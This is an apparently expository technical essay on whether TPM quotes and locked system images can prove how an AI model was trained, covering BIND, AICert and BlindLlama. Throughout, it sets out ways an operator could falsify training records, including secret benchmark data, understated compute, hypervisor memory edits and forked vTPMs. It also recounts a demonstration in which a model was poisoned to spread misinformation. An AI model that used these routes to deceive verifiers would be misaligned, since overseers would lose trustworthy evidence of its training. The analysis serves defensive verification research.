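Someone who finds the quotes on the developer's website a year later didn't send the nonces, so they have to take the verifier's word for when it sent them and when the quotes arrived. One remedy is to derive each nonce from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. An independent time-stamping service could then countersign each quote when it arrives.

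The dates support some useful conclusions even if the host isn't trusted. For example, if a research group writes new test questions in July, an evaluator can rule out that the developer trained the model with digest k₃ on them, because its weights were final by 29 June.

### Known by a date, but not necessarily used

A dated digest shows that someone knew the digest by that date. It also shows that the contents of the matching file were fixed by then, because nobody can construct a file to fit an existing digest. It doesn't show that the operator had the file. If the publisher of a data set also publishes its digest, the operator can extend that digest without downloading the data.

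The quote also does not show that the training program read the file. The operator may have extended the digest of one configuration and run the job with another. k₂ could belong to a model that someone finished last year, since 1 and 15 June are the dates when the digests were sent, not when the training happened. The operator can prove that it has the files by handing them over, but this does not show that k₂ resulted from training that started at k₁. The verifier can investigate that by re-running that part of the job.

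It is even harder to show that a model was not trained on something, such as a copyrighted book or a set of test questions, which is often what people want to know when they ask about training data. The quote supports the claim that the TPM received no other digests for register 15, but the job could still have used other files. If the operator adds 5 TB of pirated books to a 60 TB data set and omits them from the manifest, every check still passes, including a Merkle proof that the books are absent from the manifest.

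A training program can open a file without sending the TPM anything. If the verifier trusts no software on the host, it has no reason to think that anything forced the program to record the file first. Measured boot partly avoids this problem because a boot loader is recorded before it runs, even if it then skips a measurement.

### Comparison with an ordinary signature

A developer could do without the TPM and sign the list of digests with an ordinary key. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that uses ordinary signatures, but the platform holds the key instead of the developer. Users upload data, a model and training parameters, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in a fixed sequence of steps, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into the model. It signs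 every record with the same key pair. On a single machine with a consumer graphics card, producing the signed list took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The platform is a proof of concept and handles only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

If the platform is honest, its signature supports a stronger conclusion than a TPM quote from an untrusted host. The platform ran the job and hashed the files the job used, so its signature is evidence of the training as well as the list. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a neutral third party and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. But if a developer ran the platform for its own models, the signature would be no better evidence than the developer's own claim. The developer could sign two contradictory records, or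 sign one today with last year's date.

A TPM makes some of this harder. Anyone who copies an ordinary signing key can sign records on any computer, and a verifier can't distinguish them from the real ones. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on request, and replacing it regularly. This protects against copying, as a TPM does, but the device would still sign whatever list the platform sent it. A TPM quote, by contrast, contains a digest of register values that the TPM reads from its own memory, so the operator can't substitute other values.

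The TPM also preserves the order of the digests. With an ordinary key, the operator can delete or rearrange entries and sign the edited list without leaving a trace. Doing the same with register 15 requires resetting the TPM, which changes the counters.

This constrains an operator who decides to deceive partway through more than it constrains one who planned to from the start. The second operator can keep its digests in an ordinary file, edit them freely and send them to the TPM just before each quote. Dating the digests doesn't require a TPM. If the operator signs the current list together with a fresh nonce on 1, 15 and 29 June, and the verifier keeps all three lists, the verifier gets the same latest possible date for each digest as it would from quotes and will detect any later change to it. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention Rekor, a public log for signed records, as a possible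 addition to their platform, and such a log could also give other readers the dates. If a verifier already collects signed lists at regular intervals, a TPM mainly adds evidence if the operator reset the record between two of them.

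## Why can an operator with root access obtain a valid quote for a false training claim?

A TPM doesn't observe training. On its own, it records only how long it has had power, how often it has reset or restarted, and which firmware version it runs. The host supplies everything else in a training record through commands to the TPM, and an operator with root access controls the host. The operator can therefore get a valid quote for a false claim without tampering with the TPM or any other hardware.

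### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Apart from resets, a register changes only when the TPM receives a command to extend it, and the only thing the command adds to the register is a digest.
2. A digest carries no trace of how the caller obtained it or of what any program did with the file. The caller may have hashed the file, or copied the digest from a website or an old log.
3. An operator with root access can send any extend command that the training software can send.
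4. The register's final value depends only on its starting value and on the digests, in order.

Suppose one operator trains a model exactly as claimed, and its software sends the digests d₁ to dₙ. Another operator sends the same digests without training anything. Both registers start at zero and end at

R = H(… H(H(0 || d₁) || d₂) … || dₙ)

Both TPMs then sign the same PCR digest. The two quotes differ in their keys, nonces and clock values, but none of these depends on whether any training took place. A verifier therefore can't tell the true account from the false one using the training registers alone.

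The same point can be put in terms of odds, where the vertical bar means "given":

odds after the quote = odds before × P(valid quote | true claim) / P(valid quote | false claim)

If operators with false claims get valid quotes as reliably as operators with true ones, a valid quote should not change the verifier's confidence in the claim. In practice it may raise that confidence somewhat, because some dishonest operators will be careless or will change their story after an early quote. But this increase depends on a judgment about how operators behave, which the TPM's signature doesn't support.

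The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes the TPM from the *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that enforce a machine's security policy. The TPM only helps an outsider find out whether something has compromised that base. The standard allows a register to represent a physical fact. In its example, a lock's TPM has a register that holds zero when the door is closed and one when it is open. This works if the TPM gets the door's state over a secure connection, but an ordinary server has no comparable connection between its TPM and the accelerators that do the training.

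### Two runs with the same manifest

The false account doesn't have to be a complete invention. Let M be a 60 TB data set whose manifest has the digest *m*, and let U be 10 MB of questions and answers from a public benchmark. Run A trains on M. Run B trains on M and U. Both operators publish the same configuration, with digest *c*, which names M as the only training data. Each sends *c*, *m* and the digest of its own final checkpoint to a register that starts at zero:

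P_A = H(H(H(0 || c) || m) || k_A)

P_B = H(H(H(0 || c) || m) || k_B)

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, marker and nonce | Valid | Valid |
| Replay of the event log | Reaches P_A | Reaches P_B |
| Published configuration | Matches *c* | Matches *c* |
| Published manifest | Matches *m* | Matches *m* |
| Released model | Matches k_A | Matches k_B |
| Data used in training | M | M and U |
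| Training claim | True | False |

The verifier can check everything in this table except the last two rows. The two register values differ because the two models differ, but the verifier can't tell which value is right, because nobody can work out a trained model's digest without doing the training.

To catch Run B, the verifier would have to distinguish its record from that of an honest run in which M alone had produced the same model. The two records have the same digests and therefore the same register value, P_B. To investigate whether M alone could have produced that model, the verifier has to test the model or re-run part of the job. For instance, an unusually high score on the benchmark in U would be a reason for suspicion.

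Having a copy of M doesn't help the verifier either, because it only lets them confirm that *m* is the digest of M, which is true in both runs. Early quotes don't help because the operator of Run B can send *c* and *m* before training begins and then send each checkpoint's digest on time. Every digest in its record is correct, but the claim that the job used nothing else is false.

### How a training claim can be false

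A training claim depends on several links between the recorded digests and the actual computation, and any of them can fail while the quote stays valid.

| Link that fails | Example | What the digest still identifies |
|---|---|---|
| The job used the hashed file | The record names a licensed data set, but the job trained on a different one | The licensed data set |
| The file stayed the same until the job used it | Someone edited a data file after the software hashed it | The earlier version of the file |
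| The record lists every input and every update | The job read extra data, or the operator fine-tuned the model between two recorded checkpoints | The inputs and checkpoints on the list |
| The job produced the checkpoint | The weights came from an unrecorded job or from another developer's model | The released weights |
| The reported figures are accurate | The operator understated how much computation the training took | The file that contains the figures |

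Some of these failures are easier than others for a verifier to discover by other means. If the operator passes off a well-known public model as its own, anyone with a copy of that model can compare the weights. Comparing digests isn't enough, because the operator may have changed a few weights. A short round of undeclared fine-tuning is much harder to find, since the verifier may have no other version of the model for comparison.

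Self-reported figures are a special case because there is often no original object to hash. Take the amount of computation used in training. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens the total is

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If the operator went through the data twice, the true total is 1.26 × 10²⁵. The operator can still write 6.3 × 10²⁴ in the training log, hash the log and extend a PCR with the digest. The verifier can count the parameters in the released weights and the tokens in the manifest, but both counts are consistent with the lower figure, and neither shows how many times the job went through the data. The TPM's clock doesn't help, because it runs regardless of what the accelerators are doing.

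Tan and colleagues' scheme has the same limit. It ties each claim to one model's digest, which stops anyone from moving a good record to a different model, but a false claim can be tied to a digest in the same way. Their threat model includes forged provenance, and their gate quarantines a model whose evidence is missing or insufficient, but a false claim that is complete and properly signed would still pass the signature check.

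### The gap between measurement and use

A record can also become false without any intent to deceive, because a file can change between being hashed and being used. In measured boot this interval is short, because each stage hashes the next and then runs it. The first stage also runs alone on the machine. The Trusted Computing Group considers measurements meaningful only if the code that makes them controls the environment it runs in, and a power-on reset provides that control.

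A training job has neither advantage. Hashing a large data set can take hours, and the job may then spend three months reading the files from storage that other machines can write to. If a colleague corrects a formatting error in one file during that time, the manifest no longer matches the data.

The training software can shorten the interval by hashing each batch of examples in memory just before using it. The hash then covers the version that the job read, so it catches the colleague's correction. But an operator with root access can still write to the program's memory after the hash, or replace the program with one that hashes one batch and trains on another.

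The gap affects code as well as data. A digest computed when a program loads describes the program only at that moment, and an attacker may alter the program while it runs. Repeating the measurement narrows the gap but does not close it. Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn make this objection in *BIND* (2005) to Copilot, an earlier system in which extra hardware hashed a machine's memory at intervals. An intrusion that began and ended between two of these checks could go unnoticed.

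### BIND

Their own design, BIND, is an early and serious attempt to link a piece of data to the code that produced it. The programmer marks the beginning and end of the critical code, and BIND does the following each time the code runs:

1. It checks the signature attached to each input.
2. It hashes the code together with the memory addresses of the inputs, which gives a digest *h*.
3. It blocks the operating system and peripheral devices from changing the code's memory, and then lets the code run.
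4. When the code finishes, BIND has the TPM sign the output together with *h*.

BIND assumes that the operating system may be malicious, so it covers an operator with root access. It runs inside a *secure kernel*, a small program with more privilege than the operating system. A special mode of AMD's processors protects this kernel. The TPM's signing key can be used only from a locality (a TPM access level) reserved for the secure kernel. If an interrupt returns control to the operating system while the code being attested is running, the secure kernel saves the processor's state and checks that the operating system has restored it correctly before the code continues. The verifier has to trust the secure kernel, which it can identify through measured boot.

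Because BIND checks the signatures on the inputs before it signs the output, one signature can cover a whole chain of programs. If BIND were applied to training, the critical code would turn one checkpoint into the next and accept only checkpoints that BIND had signed. A valid signature on the last checkpoint would then show that approved code had carried out every step.

The chain has to start with data that no attested program produced, which Shi and colleagues call *primitive* data. BIND can't guarantee the integrity of this data, so they suggest having a trusted authority sign it or having the code check that it is well formed. Training data is primitive, so the operator of Run B could feed U to approved training code. The signature wouldn't reveal this, because *h* covers the addresses of the inputs, not their contents.

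The training code could solve this by hashing everything it reads and including the result in its output. Shi and colleagues recommend a similar measure to stop an operating system from swapping one validly signed input for another. They suggest labeling each piece of data with its intended use before BIND signs it. If the code in Run B hashed every input, it would output a digest that covers U as well as M. If the operator changed the code to leave U out, *h* would change. If the operator fine-tuned the model after the job, BIND's signature wouldn't match the released weights.

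One case study of the BIND design covers computing projects such as SETI@home, in which volunteers run pieces of a scientific calculation on their own machines. Like a training operator, the volunteers control their computers and may want credit for work they haven't done. Under BIND, the project would receive each result with a signature identifying the code that produced it. Shi and colleagues assume that the volunteers attack only through software.

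BIND's design doesn't carry over directly to training large models. It works best if the critical code is small enough for someone to examine thoroughly, because a malicious input could exploit a bug and take control of the code after BIND has hashed it. Training programs depend on large libraries. They also do most of their work on accelerators, which are peripheral devices of the kind that BIND locks out.

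### Simpler restrictions on the caller

BIND needs a component that root can't control. Several simpler measures use only the TPM's ordinary features or the training program itself. Most have some value, but none ties a digest to a computation if the operator controls the program that sends the digest.

A register password would not stop an operator with root access from adding entries to the record. The TPM requires authorization for every extension, and some platforms may have registers that accept a password. If the training program set this password and kept it secret, other users of a shared server couldn't add entries. But the operator can read the password from the program's memory, or set it before the program does, because it returns to empty after every TPM Reset or Restart.

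Some registers may instead require a *policy*, a set of conditions that only the holder of the platform's authorization, normally the firmware, can change. For example, a policy can require other registers to hold particular values, so that the TPM accepts training digests only if the machine started with approved software. The digests are then no more reliable than the boot measurements in those other registers.

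Ordinary programs cannot extend a TPM register that only accepts extensions from localities above 0. But the kernel controls which programs can access the memory addresses for each locality, and an operator with root access can usually load its own code into the kernel. BIND can rely on a locality only because its secure kernel blocks the operating system from accessing those addresses.

The standard also mentions a virtual TPM that gives each program an identifier and sets a register's initial value to the identifier of the program allowed to change it. The register's value would then depend on which program changed it, but it still wouldn't show what that program had computed. The operator could change the program's memory or give it different data.

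If the caller sends a whole file for the TPM to hash, the digest is certain to match the bytes the TPM received. The register value doesn't show whether the TPM did the hashing, but the TPM can separately sign an audit record of the commands it has carried out. A verifier could use that record to check that the file passed through the TPM, which would rule out a caller who had only the digest. But the TPM hashes a copy, while the training program reads its data from the host's storage, so the operator can send M to the TPM and give both M and U to the training program.

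Extending a register after each of a job's 100,000 steps would not stop the operator of Run B from leaving U out of the manifest. Run B is a real training run, so its operator can record the digest of a real intermediate model at every step. More frequent extensions, combined with regular quotes, would make it harder to invent a training history, because the operator would have to prepare far more of it in advance. The record would also give a verifier more points from which to re-run the job.

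The training program could sign each digest with a key that only it is supposed to know. This stops outsiders from forging entries, for instance as digests travel between machines, but root can read the key from memory and sign anything with it. Storing the key in the TPM prevents copying, but the operator can still alter the program that uses it, or leave the program alone and give it a different data set. Shi and colleagues describe the general problem as data falsification. Ordinary cryptography doesn't protect against a corrupted program that holds the correct keys, because it is indistinguishable from a legitimate one. A secret is more useful if the hardware prevents root from reading or altering the program that holds it.

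### Recording the software along with the job

The idea of putting a job's inputs and results into a TPM comes from research on *provenance*, the record of where data came from and how people and programs have processed it. In *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance*, presented at a 2010 workshop, McDaniel, Butler and colleagues asked where on a computer to put a secure recorder. In *Trusted Computing and Provenance*, presented at the same workshop, Lyle and Martin proposed a system for scientific computing that closely resembles today's training records.

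In this design, a remote machine receives a job, hashes it and extends the digest into register 11. It runs the job, then hashes the result and extends that digest into the same register. The TPM signs registers 0 to 11, and the machine sends the quote and the log to a central store. Registers 0 to 10 cover the machine's software, because each program hashes the next one before loading it. The store can therefore link a result to the exact software on the machine that produced it, and scientists can find results affected by a known bug.

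Lyle and Martin recognize that operators may be dishonest, since researchers may have their own reasons to falsify data, but they conclude that only tampering with the hardware could create a false record. This is wrong for register 11 on its own, because two extend commands can record any job with any result. Their argument depends on the other registers. The digests in register 11 are believable if the log lists every program that ran and none of those programs would send a false digest or let the administrator send one.

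That is a demanding condition, although checking the list is manageable. Lyle and Martin estimate from data for 2006 to 2009 that a typical web service needs about 22 updates a year, with fewer than 500 new hash values. The harder problem is that the list, as they acknowledge, stops at the level of applications and omits configuration files, environment variables and code that a program generates as it runs. Their system also measures a program only the first time it runs, so the log doesn't preserve the exact order of execution.

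Run B can exploit this omission by using the same firmware, kernel, libraries and training program as Run A, but with one extra data path in a configuration file that nobody measures. Registers 0 to 10 would then have the same values in both runs. The difference would show only if the measured training program hashed the settings it actually used and every file it opened, and the operator could not change that program or its memory after the measurement.

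## Can a measured, locked system image make the recorded digests believable?

Lyle and Martin's design depends on a list of every program on an ordinary machine, where administrators can change settings that nobody measures. A *locked system image* makes that list much easier to judge. The image contains the operating system, the measuring software and the training program, and provides no way to log in. Once the machine starts, its software hashes the inputs, trains the model and hashes the result without outside help. In this section, the operator can choose the job and start, stop or replace the virtual machine, but doesn't control the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it.

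### Quoting the boot registers with the training registers

The verifier asks for one quote that covers both the boot registers and the registers with the training digests. If the quote passes the usual checks, the verifier can reason as follows:

1. The boot registers match the reference values of a known image, so the machine started that image.
2. While the image runs, only its measuring software can extend the training registers.
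3. The measuring software hashes the same files that the training program uses.
4. The training digests therefore describe the job that ran.

The TPM provides evidence only for step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how the software behaves, which someone has to establish by examining the image.

A suitable locked image would expose Run B, in which the operator declared the data set M but also trained on the benchmark questions U. U could reach the training program only through the measuring software, which would record it.

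A single quote should cover both the boot registers and the training registers. With separate quotes, the operator could start the approved image and get a quote over the boot registers, then restart with its own system and get one over the training registers. A verifier could detect the restart by comparing the reset counters in the two quotes, but a single quote prevents this attack because a restart clears both groups of registers.

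### How one register can cover a whole system

Recent Linux systems can start from a *unified kernel image*, a single file that combines the kernel, the first start-up programs and the kernel's command line (its start-up settings). The firmware hashes this file and extends the digest into PCR 4 before running it. Most of the system's programs are in a separate file system, which may be too large to hash at every start.

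A Linux feature called dm-verity connects the two. When someone builds the image, the build tool divides the file system into blocks, computes a Merkle tree over them and writes the root *v* into the kernel's command line. In simplified form, the firmware then extends PCR 4 with

u = H(kernel || start-up programs || command line containing v)

Whenever the running kernel reads a block, it hashes the block and checks the result against *v*. If the operator changes one byte of the measuring software on disk, the check fails. If the operator also computes a new root to match the changed disk, *u* changes and PCR 4 no longer matches.

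The command line could also come from outside the image. According to the UAPI Group, systemd's start-up program extends PCR 12 with any command line that replaces the built-in one, and PCR 13 with any added system extensions. On machines that use this program, the verifier can therefore require both registers to be zero. An operator who used a replacement command line to supply a different *v* or open a maintenance shell would leave a digest in PCR 12.

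AWS's *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* describes such an image, which combines a unified kernel image with a read-only file system and dm-verity. Many programs write to certain system folders, so the sample provides a temporary writable layer in memory, which disappears at the next restart.

The boot measurements describe the system only as it started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* notes that a lasting software change made after launch alters the measurements only when the machine restarts. Until then, the boot registers keep their approved values, so the image has to prevent anyone from changing the running software.

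### Conditions for a believable record

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The verifier has reliable reference values | The operator starts a modified image, and the verifier can't recognize it |
| Others can rebuild the same image from published source code | The builder adds code that the published source doesn't show |
| Nobody can log in or attach a debugger | An administrator sends false digests while the boot registers still match |
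| The file system is read-only and verified | The operator replaces the measuring software on disk, and PCR 4 stays the same |
| Every input enters through the measuring software | The job reads extra data that the record omits |
| The training program reads the same bytes that the software hashed | Someone changes a file after the software has hashed it |

Reference values are easiest to get when a build always produces the same measurements. AWS provides a tool that computes them from the unified kernel image at build time. The verifier shouldn't simply accept the operator's copy of these values, because the operator could compute them from a modified image.

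Rebuilding the image is a good check, but two builds of the same source code often differ. Build tools may insert the build time or list files in a different order, and either changes the digest. A *reproducible* build removes such differences. Without one, the verifier can build an image itself and require the operator to use it, or trust whoever built the existing one.

Removing passwords isn't enough to close the login routes. According to AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description*, the AWS sample also removes SSH, AWS's browser-based connection tool and the serial console. Training code supplied by the developer can also extend the registers with arbitrary values if it has access to the TPM. The measuring software should run that code in a container that can't reach the TPM or change the measuring software's memory.

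Settings that arrive over the network or from the cloud provider's configuration service can change what the job does, so they count as inputs along with the data files. When the job streams a large data set from remote storage, the software can hash each batch in memory and pass on that same copy. A locked image gives nobody the access needed to alter that copy.

### AICert, from start to finish

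AICert is an open-source tool that produces training records in this way. Mithril Security, a startup that develops secure computing tools for AI, built it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept, with fine-tuning as a stand-in for full training.

AICert grew out of an earlier demonstration by Mithril Security. Millet recounts in *AICert v1.0* that the company altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change. AICert is meant to let users find out which training job produced a model before they use it.

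The job runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, by default on a virtual machine with one Nvidia A100 accelerator. The training program is Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning tool that takes its settings from a text file. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the project's README, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), describe the following procedure:

1. The AI builder, who is the operator here, runs a script that builds the image and uploads it to Azure. The script also computes reference values for the boot registers.
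2. The builder's client program starts a virtual machine from the image, and the start-up software extends the boot registers.
3. A server program in the image hashes its certificate for encrypted connections and extends the digest into PCR 15.
4. The client gets a quote and compares the boot registers with the reference values. It ends the connection if they differ.
5. The client sends the Axolotl configuration. The server downloads the base model and the other inputs that the configuration names, hashes them and extends PCR 14.
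6. The server puts the inputs in a container and runs Axolotl there with no connection to the outside.
7. The server hashes the outputs and extends PCR 8.
8. The server requests a quote over all the registers and returns the certificate with the fine-tuned model.

The digest in PCR 15 ties the quote to the server at the other end of the connection. Without it, an impostor could forward a genuine quote from a locked machine and pretend to be that machine, as Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* explains for a related product.

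Step 6 is the main protection against a case like Run B. Axolotl can't download U during the job because the container has no network access. To use U, the builder has to name it in the configuration, and the server then records it in PCR 14.

The rest of the virtual machine is slightly less isolated. According to the README, the firewall blocks all traffic except name lookups and connections within the machine, but the printed rules also allow web requests to two Azure addresses. One supplies *user data*, which the builder can attach to a virtual machine. The other is used by Azure's management agent, which lets an account owner run scripts on a machine without logging in. A verifier should check that the image doesn't include the agent and that the server hashes any user data that affects the job.

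### Checking an AICert certificate

The AICert software automatically compares the boot registers with known values. It has no known values for PCRs 8, 14 and 15, so end users have to compare their contents by hand, according to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*. Nobody can predict the digest of a newly trained model, but software could look up the digests of public inputs, which exist beforehand. When users check by hand, the strength of the evidence depends on whether they find the right digests and compare them carefully.

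Some of the input digests use SHA-1, an older hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to create two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A builder who prepared both files could publish the harmless one and train on the other. This attack doesn't work against a data set that somebody else published, because the builder would need to match an existing digest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

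The documentation is inconsistent about which registers hold the record. The attestation page first places the inputs and weights in "the last two PCRs", which would ordinarily mean 22 and 23, and software can reset 23 at any time. Later, the same page lists register 14 for the inputs and 8 for the outputs. The tech overview gives the same numbers, but it also says the start-up process updates registers 0 to 13, including 8. The README's sample reference values cover only registers 0 to 4, 12 and 13.

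Before replaying the log, a verifier has to know what PCR 8 held when the server first used it. If the machine starts directly from a unified kernel image, the register should still hold zero, because only the boot loader GRUB commonly extends it. If the machine boots through GRUB, the replay also has to include GRUB's entries. Because the server uses separate registers, the quote also doesn't show whether it extended PCR 14 before PCR 8, so the verifier relies on the server's code for the order of inputs and outputs.

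AICert's sample reference values, including PCR 4, are identical to those in the README of BlindLlama-v2, another Mithril Security project, although the two projects package different software. The sample values are therefore only illustrative and can't identify a trustworthy AICert image. The builder's own script generates the actual values, and an outside verifier should run the build independently and check whether the results match.

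### What the certificate supports

Mithril Security describes AICert certificates as "irrefutable proof of model provenance", and Aguirre and Millet use similar words. The trust model in the tech overview is more modest. Users have to trust the cloud provider, which runs the virtual TPM. They also have to trust that AICert's image, server and verification software contain no backdoors, and the company asks the community to inspect the code. A more accurate description of a certificate that passes every check would be:

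*If Azure's virtual TPM and hypervisor worked correctly, and the measured image meets the conditions for a believable record, then Axolotl ran with the recorded configuration on the recorded base model and data, and produced the recorded weights.*

This is still far stronger evidence than a quote from a machine whose operator has root access. For example, Aguirre and Millet say a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning used no additional data, which is a reasonable conclusion for the certified job if both assumptions hold.

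AICert doesn't support Mithril Security's broader claims, because it covers only fine-tuning and the base model already contains the effects of much earlier training. The company's product page, *AICert*, offers proof that training used no copyrighted or biased data. In the README's example, AICert fine-tunes a version of TinyLlama, a small open language model, on a sample of 2,000 instructions. The certificate can identify that version but provides no evidence about the data TinyLlama's developers used.

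A dishonest builder could exploit this gap by first training a model on U using an ordinary machine and uploading the result under a new name. The builder would then run an AICert job with that model as the base and M as the only data set. Every digest in the certificate would be correct, but the final model would still have learned from U. To rule this out, the verifier would need a similar certificate for the base model and for any model it came from.

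The content of the recorded files also needs separate inspection. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project doesn't detect poisoned models or data sets, although earlier in the same article they say a verifier can establish that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* likewise leaves inspecting the code and data to users and the AI community.

AICert takes its computation figure from the Transformers library, which Axolotl uses for training. The library estimates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of data it processes, rather than reading a counter on the accelerator. Mithril Security considers this more accurate than multiplying the accelerator's maximum speed by the training time. A locked image makes the figure better evidence because the builder can't replace it with a lower one. The figure still leaves out the computation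 used to train the base model, which is usually much larger.

Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, part of the documentation for BlindLlama, warns that Azure provided no signed endorsement of the TPM's attestation key. Without that endorsement, a builder could use an imitation TPM on an ordinary computer to produce a quote that looks genuine. A verifier should reject any AICert certificate that lacks a valid Azure endorsement of the key.

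In 2024, Aguirre and Millet reported that no third party had audited AICert and that nobody had tested its robustness. It worked only on Azure and only with publicly available data. Its documentation lists support for other clouds and for one or more accelerators as "coming soon", though the default machine already has an accelerator.

AICert appears to be dormant. The last recorded change to its public code was on 25 June 2024, about a month before the Future of Life Institute announced the project, and an index of software repositories still listed that change as the latest in May 2025. In August 2025, RAND's security guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* described AICert as still under development and advised against using it in production. AICert's README contains the same warning.

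### BlindLlama and AWS's attestation service

Mithril Security applied the same design to serving models in BlindLlama, to show users that its own administrators couldn't read their prompts. The server records digests of its code, the model's weights and its connection certificate in the TPM. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks the quote and refuses to connect if a value is wrong. Mithril Security's *Trust model* therefore removes the company, as the AI provider, from the list of parties that users must trust, but keeps the cloud provider's hardware and hypervisor on it.

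The second version, described in Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), can serve Llama 2 7B or GPT-2. Its production image has no shell or SSH access. A separate disk holds the model and the serving software, and the disk's dm-verity root goes into PCR 15. The project is a prototype, and the last code change shown is from March 2025.

This design suits serving a model better than training one. The weights are already finished, so their digest can be a reference value, and the user's software can check everything automatically. If a training certificate and a serving quote identify the same weights, the user could also connect the model that answers a prompt to the job that produced it.

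Locked images have since become a commercial cloud service. AWS made its attestation service generally available in September 2025, including for machines with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS 2025). Customers could already remove their own administrators' access, but they couldn't verify that a particular machine was configured that way. The service supplies tools for building an image, computing its reference values and obtaining signed register values from a running machine. It doesn't create a training record, so a developer would have to add the measuring software. The developer is also responsible for configuring the image, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*.

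AWS's key service can also refuse to decrypt a file unless the machine's measurements match the expected values. The owner of a private data set could use this to release the data only to an approved training image. The verifier still depends on AWS for the earliest start-up code. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCRs 0 and 1 have constant values, which lets AWS update that code without changing the measurements.

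### Why ordinary training clusters are harder to lock

AICert's default job uses one machine with one accelerator, but large models are trained on clusters that administrators maintain while the job is running. Administrators replace failed parts, update accelerator drivers and investigate stalled jobs, often by attaching a debugger to a running program. A debugger can also change that program's memory, so the access an administrator needs to repair a job is enough to falsify its record.

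A cluster also can't follow AICert's rule of training without a network, because its machines constantly exchange the results of their calculations and usually read data from shared storage. In a common arrangement, each machine computes an update to the weights from its own batch of data, and the job averages all the updates. One unlocked machine out of 128 could therefore compute its updates from U and influence the whole model. To prevent this, every machine would need a locked image and would need to check the others' quotes before accepting data from them.

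Reference values also multiply quickly. In April 2026, Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gave the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three sets of start-up files:

3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one hardware model

Five hardware models bring the total to 360. A single locked image would reduce it to 15 because only the firmware would vary, but someone would still have to supply the firmware values. No public database lists them, and most manufacturers don't publish their own. Even identical machines may measure components in a different order each time they start.

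The usual alternative is to check the event log entry by entry, for instance by accepting any kernel with a trusted signature. An update then changes one entry and doesn't require a new reference value for the whole register. This is practical for general maintenance, but many more systems pass the check. For a training record, the verifier would have to know that none of those systems lets an administrator send false digests.

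A three-month training run would span five or six software updates at the rate that Lyle and Martin estimated for a web service. A verifier that compares file hashes with an approved list can't distinguish a legitimate update from an attack, as *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out. The paper proposes an intermediate software repository that modifies packages so that each installation changes the system in a predictable way.

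Keylime, an open-source system for checking fleets of machines, combines TPM quotes with the Linux kernel's record of files. *PRA-TLS* (2026) reports experiments in which unexpected updates caused false alarms on such systems. They also identified five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Better file records would reduce both problems, but an administrator could still use a command shell to send a false digest to the TPM. The shell is a normal, approved program, and its own digest stays the same whatever the administrator does with it.

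A cluster could still switch between a locked image for training and an ordinary one for repairs. Before a repair, the measuring software would save a checkpoint, record its digest and obtain a quote. Engineers could then restart the machines in the ordinary image, which gives them full access. Afterwards, the locked image would load the checkpoint and record its digest again. If the two digests match, the saved model was not changed during the repair. This would work for hardware replacements and driver tests, but less well for faults that appear only while the whole job is running.

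## What if the operator also controls the hardware or the hypervisor?

A locked image keeps administrators out of the running system, but it can't restrict the layer beneath it. On a rented virtual machine, that layer is the provider's hypervisor, so AICert's users have to trust Azure. On a company's own servers, it is the company's hypervisor or the hardware itself. We assume here that the image meets every condition for a believable record, and that only the party controlling the layer below it changes.

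### Three arrangements of control

| Arrangement | Who could falsify the record | What that party would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer rents a virtual machine, and an independent provider runs the hypervisor and the vTPM | The provider, or the developer with help from inside the provider | Change the vTPM's registers or the virtual machine's memory |
| A company runs the job on its own hypervisor and vTPM | The company, using only software | The same |
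| A company runs the image directly on its own servers, which have discrete or firmware TPMs | The company, if it can attack the hardware | Change the server's memory, reset the TPM separately from the server, or extract the TPM's keys |

In every arrangement, the manufacturer or authority that certifies the TPM's keys could also vouch for a false one.

A company can deceive a verifier most easily if it runs its own vTPM. It can write P₅ into register 15 without sending any extend commands. It can set PCR 4 to the approved image's value without starting the image. It could also save a copy of the virtual machine and its vTPM after the software has recorded *c* and *m*, then continue from that copy twice, producing two different histories, neither of which would show a reset.

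The verifier should be able to recognize this arrangement from the AK's certificate, because no chip manufacturer certifies a vTPM's keys and the certificate chain leads back to the company. The company could also provide a quote from the server's physical TPM that covers the hypervisor and the vTPM program. The verifier could then check that both are known software, but this evidence would depend on the physical TPM and on nobody having altered the hypervisor since it started.

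### Changes to memory after boot

A TPM doesn't protect main memory. Suppose the approved image starts and the firmware extends PCR 4 with the image's digest *u*. The hypervisor assigns the virtual machine its memory and can normally write to that memory. It could wait until the measuring software has hashed a batch from the data set M, then replace that batch with benchmark questions from U before the training program reads it. It could also change the measuring software to skip a file. Neither change sends anything to the TPM, so PCR 4 still has the value it got from the approved image.

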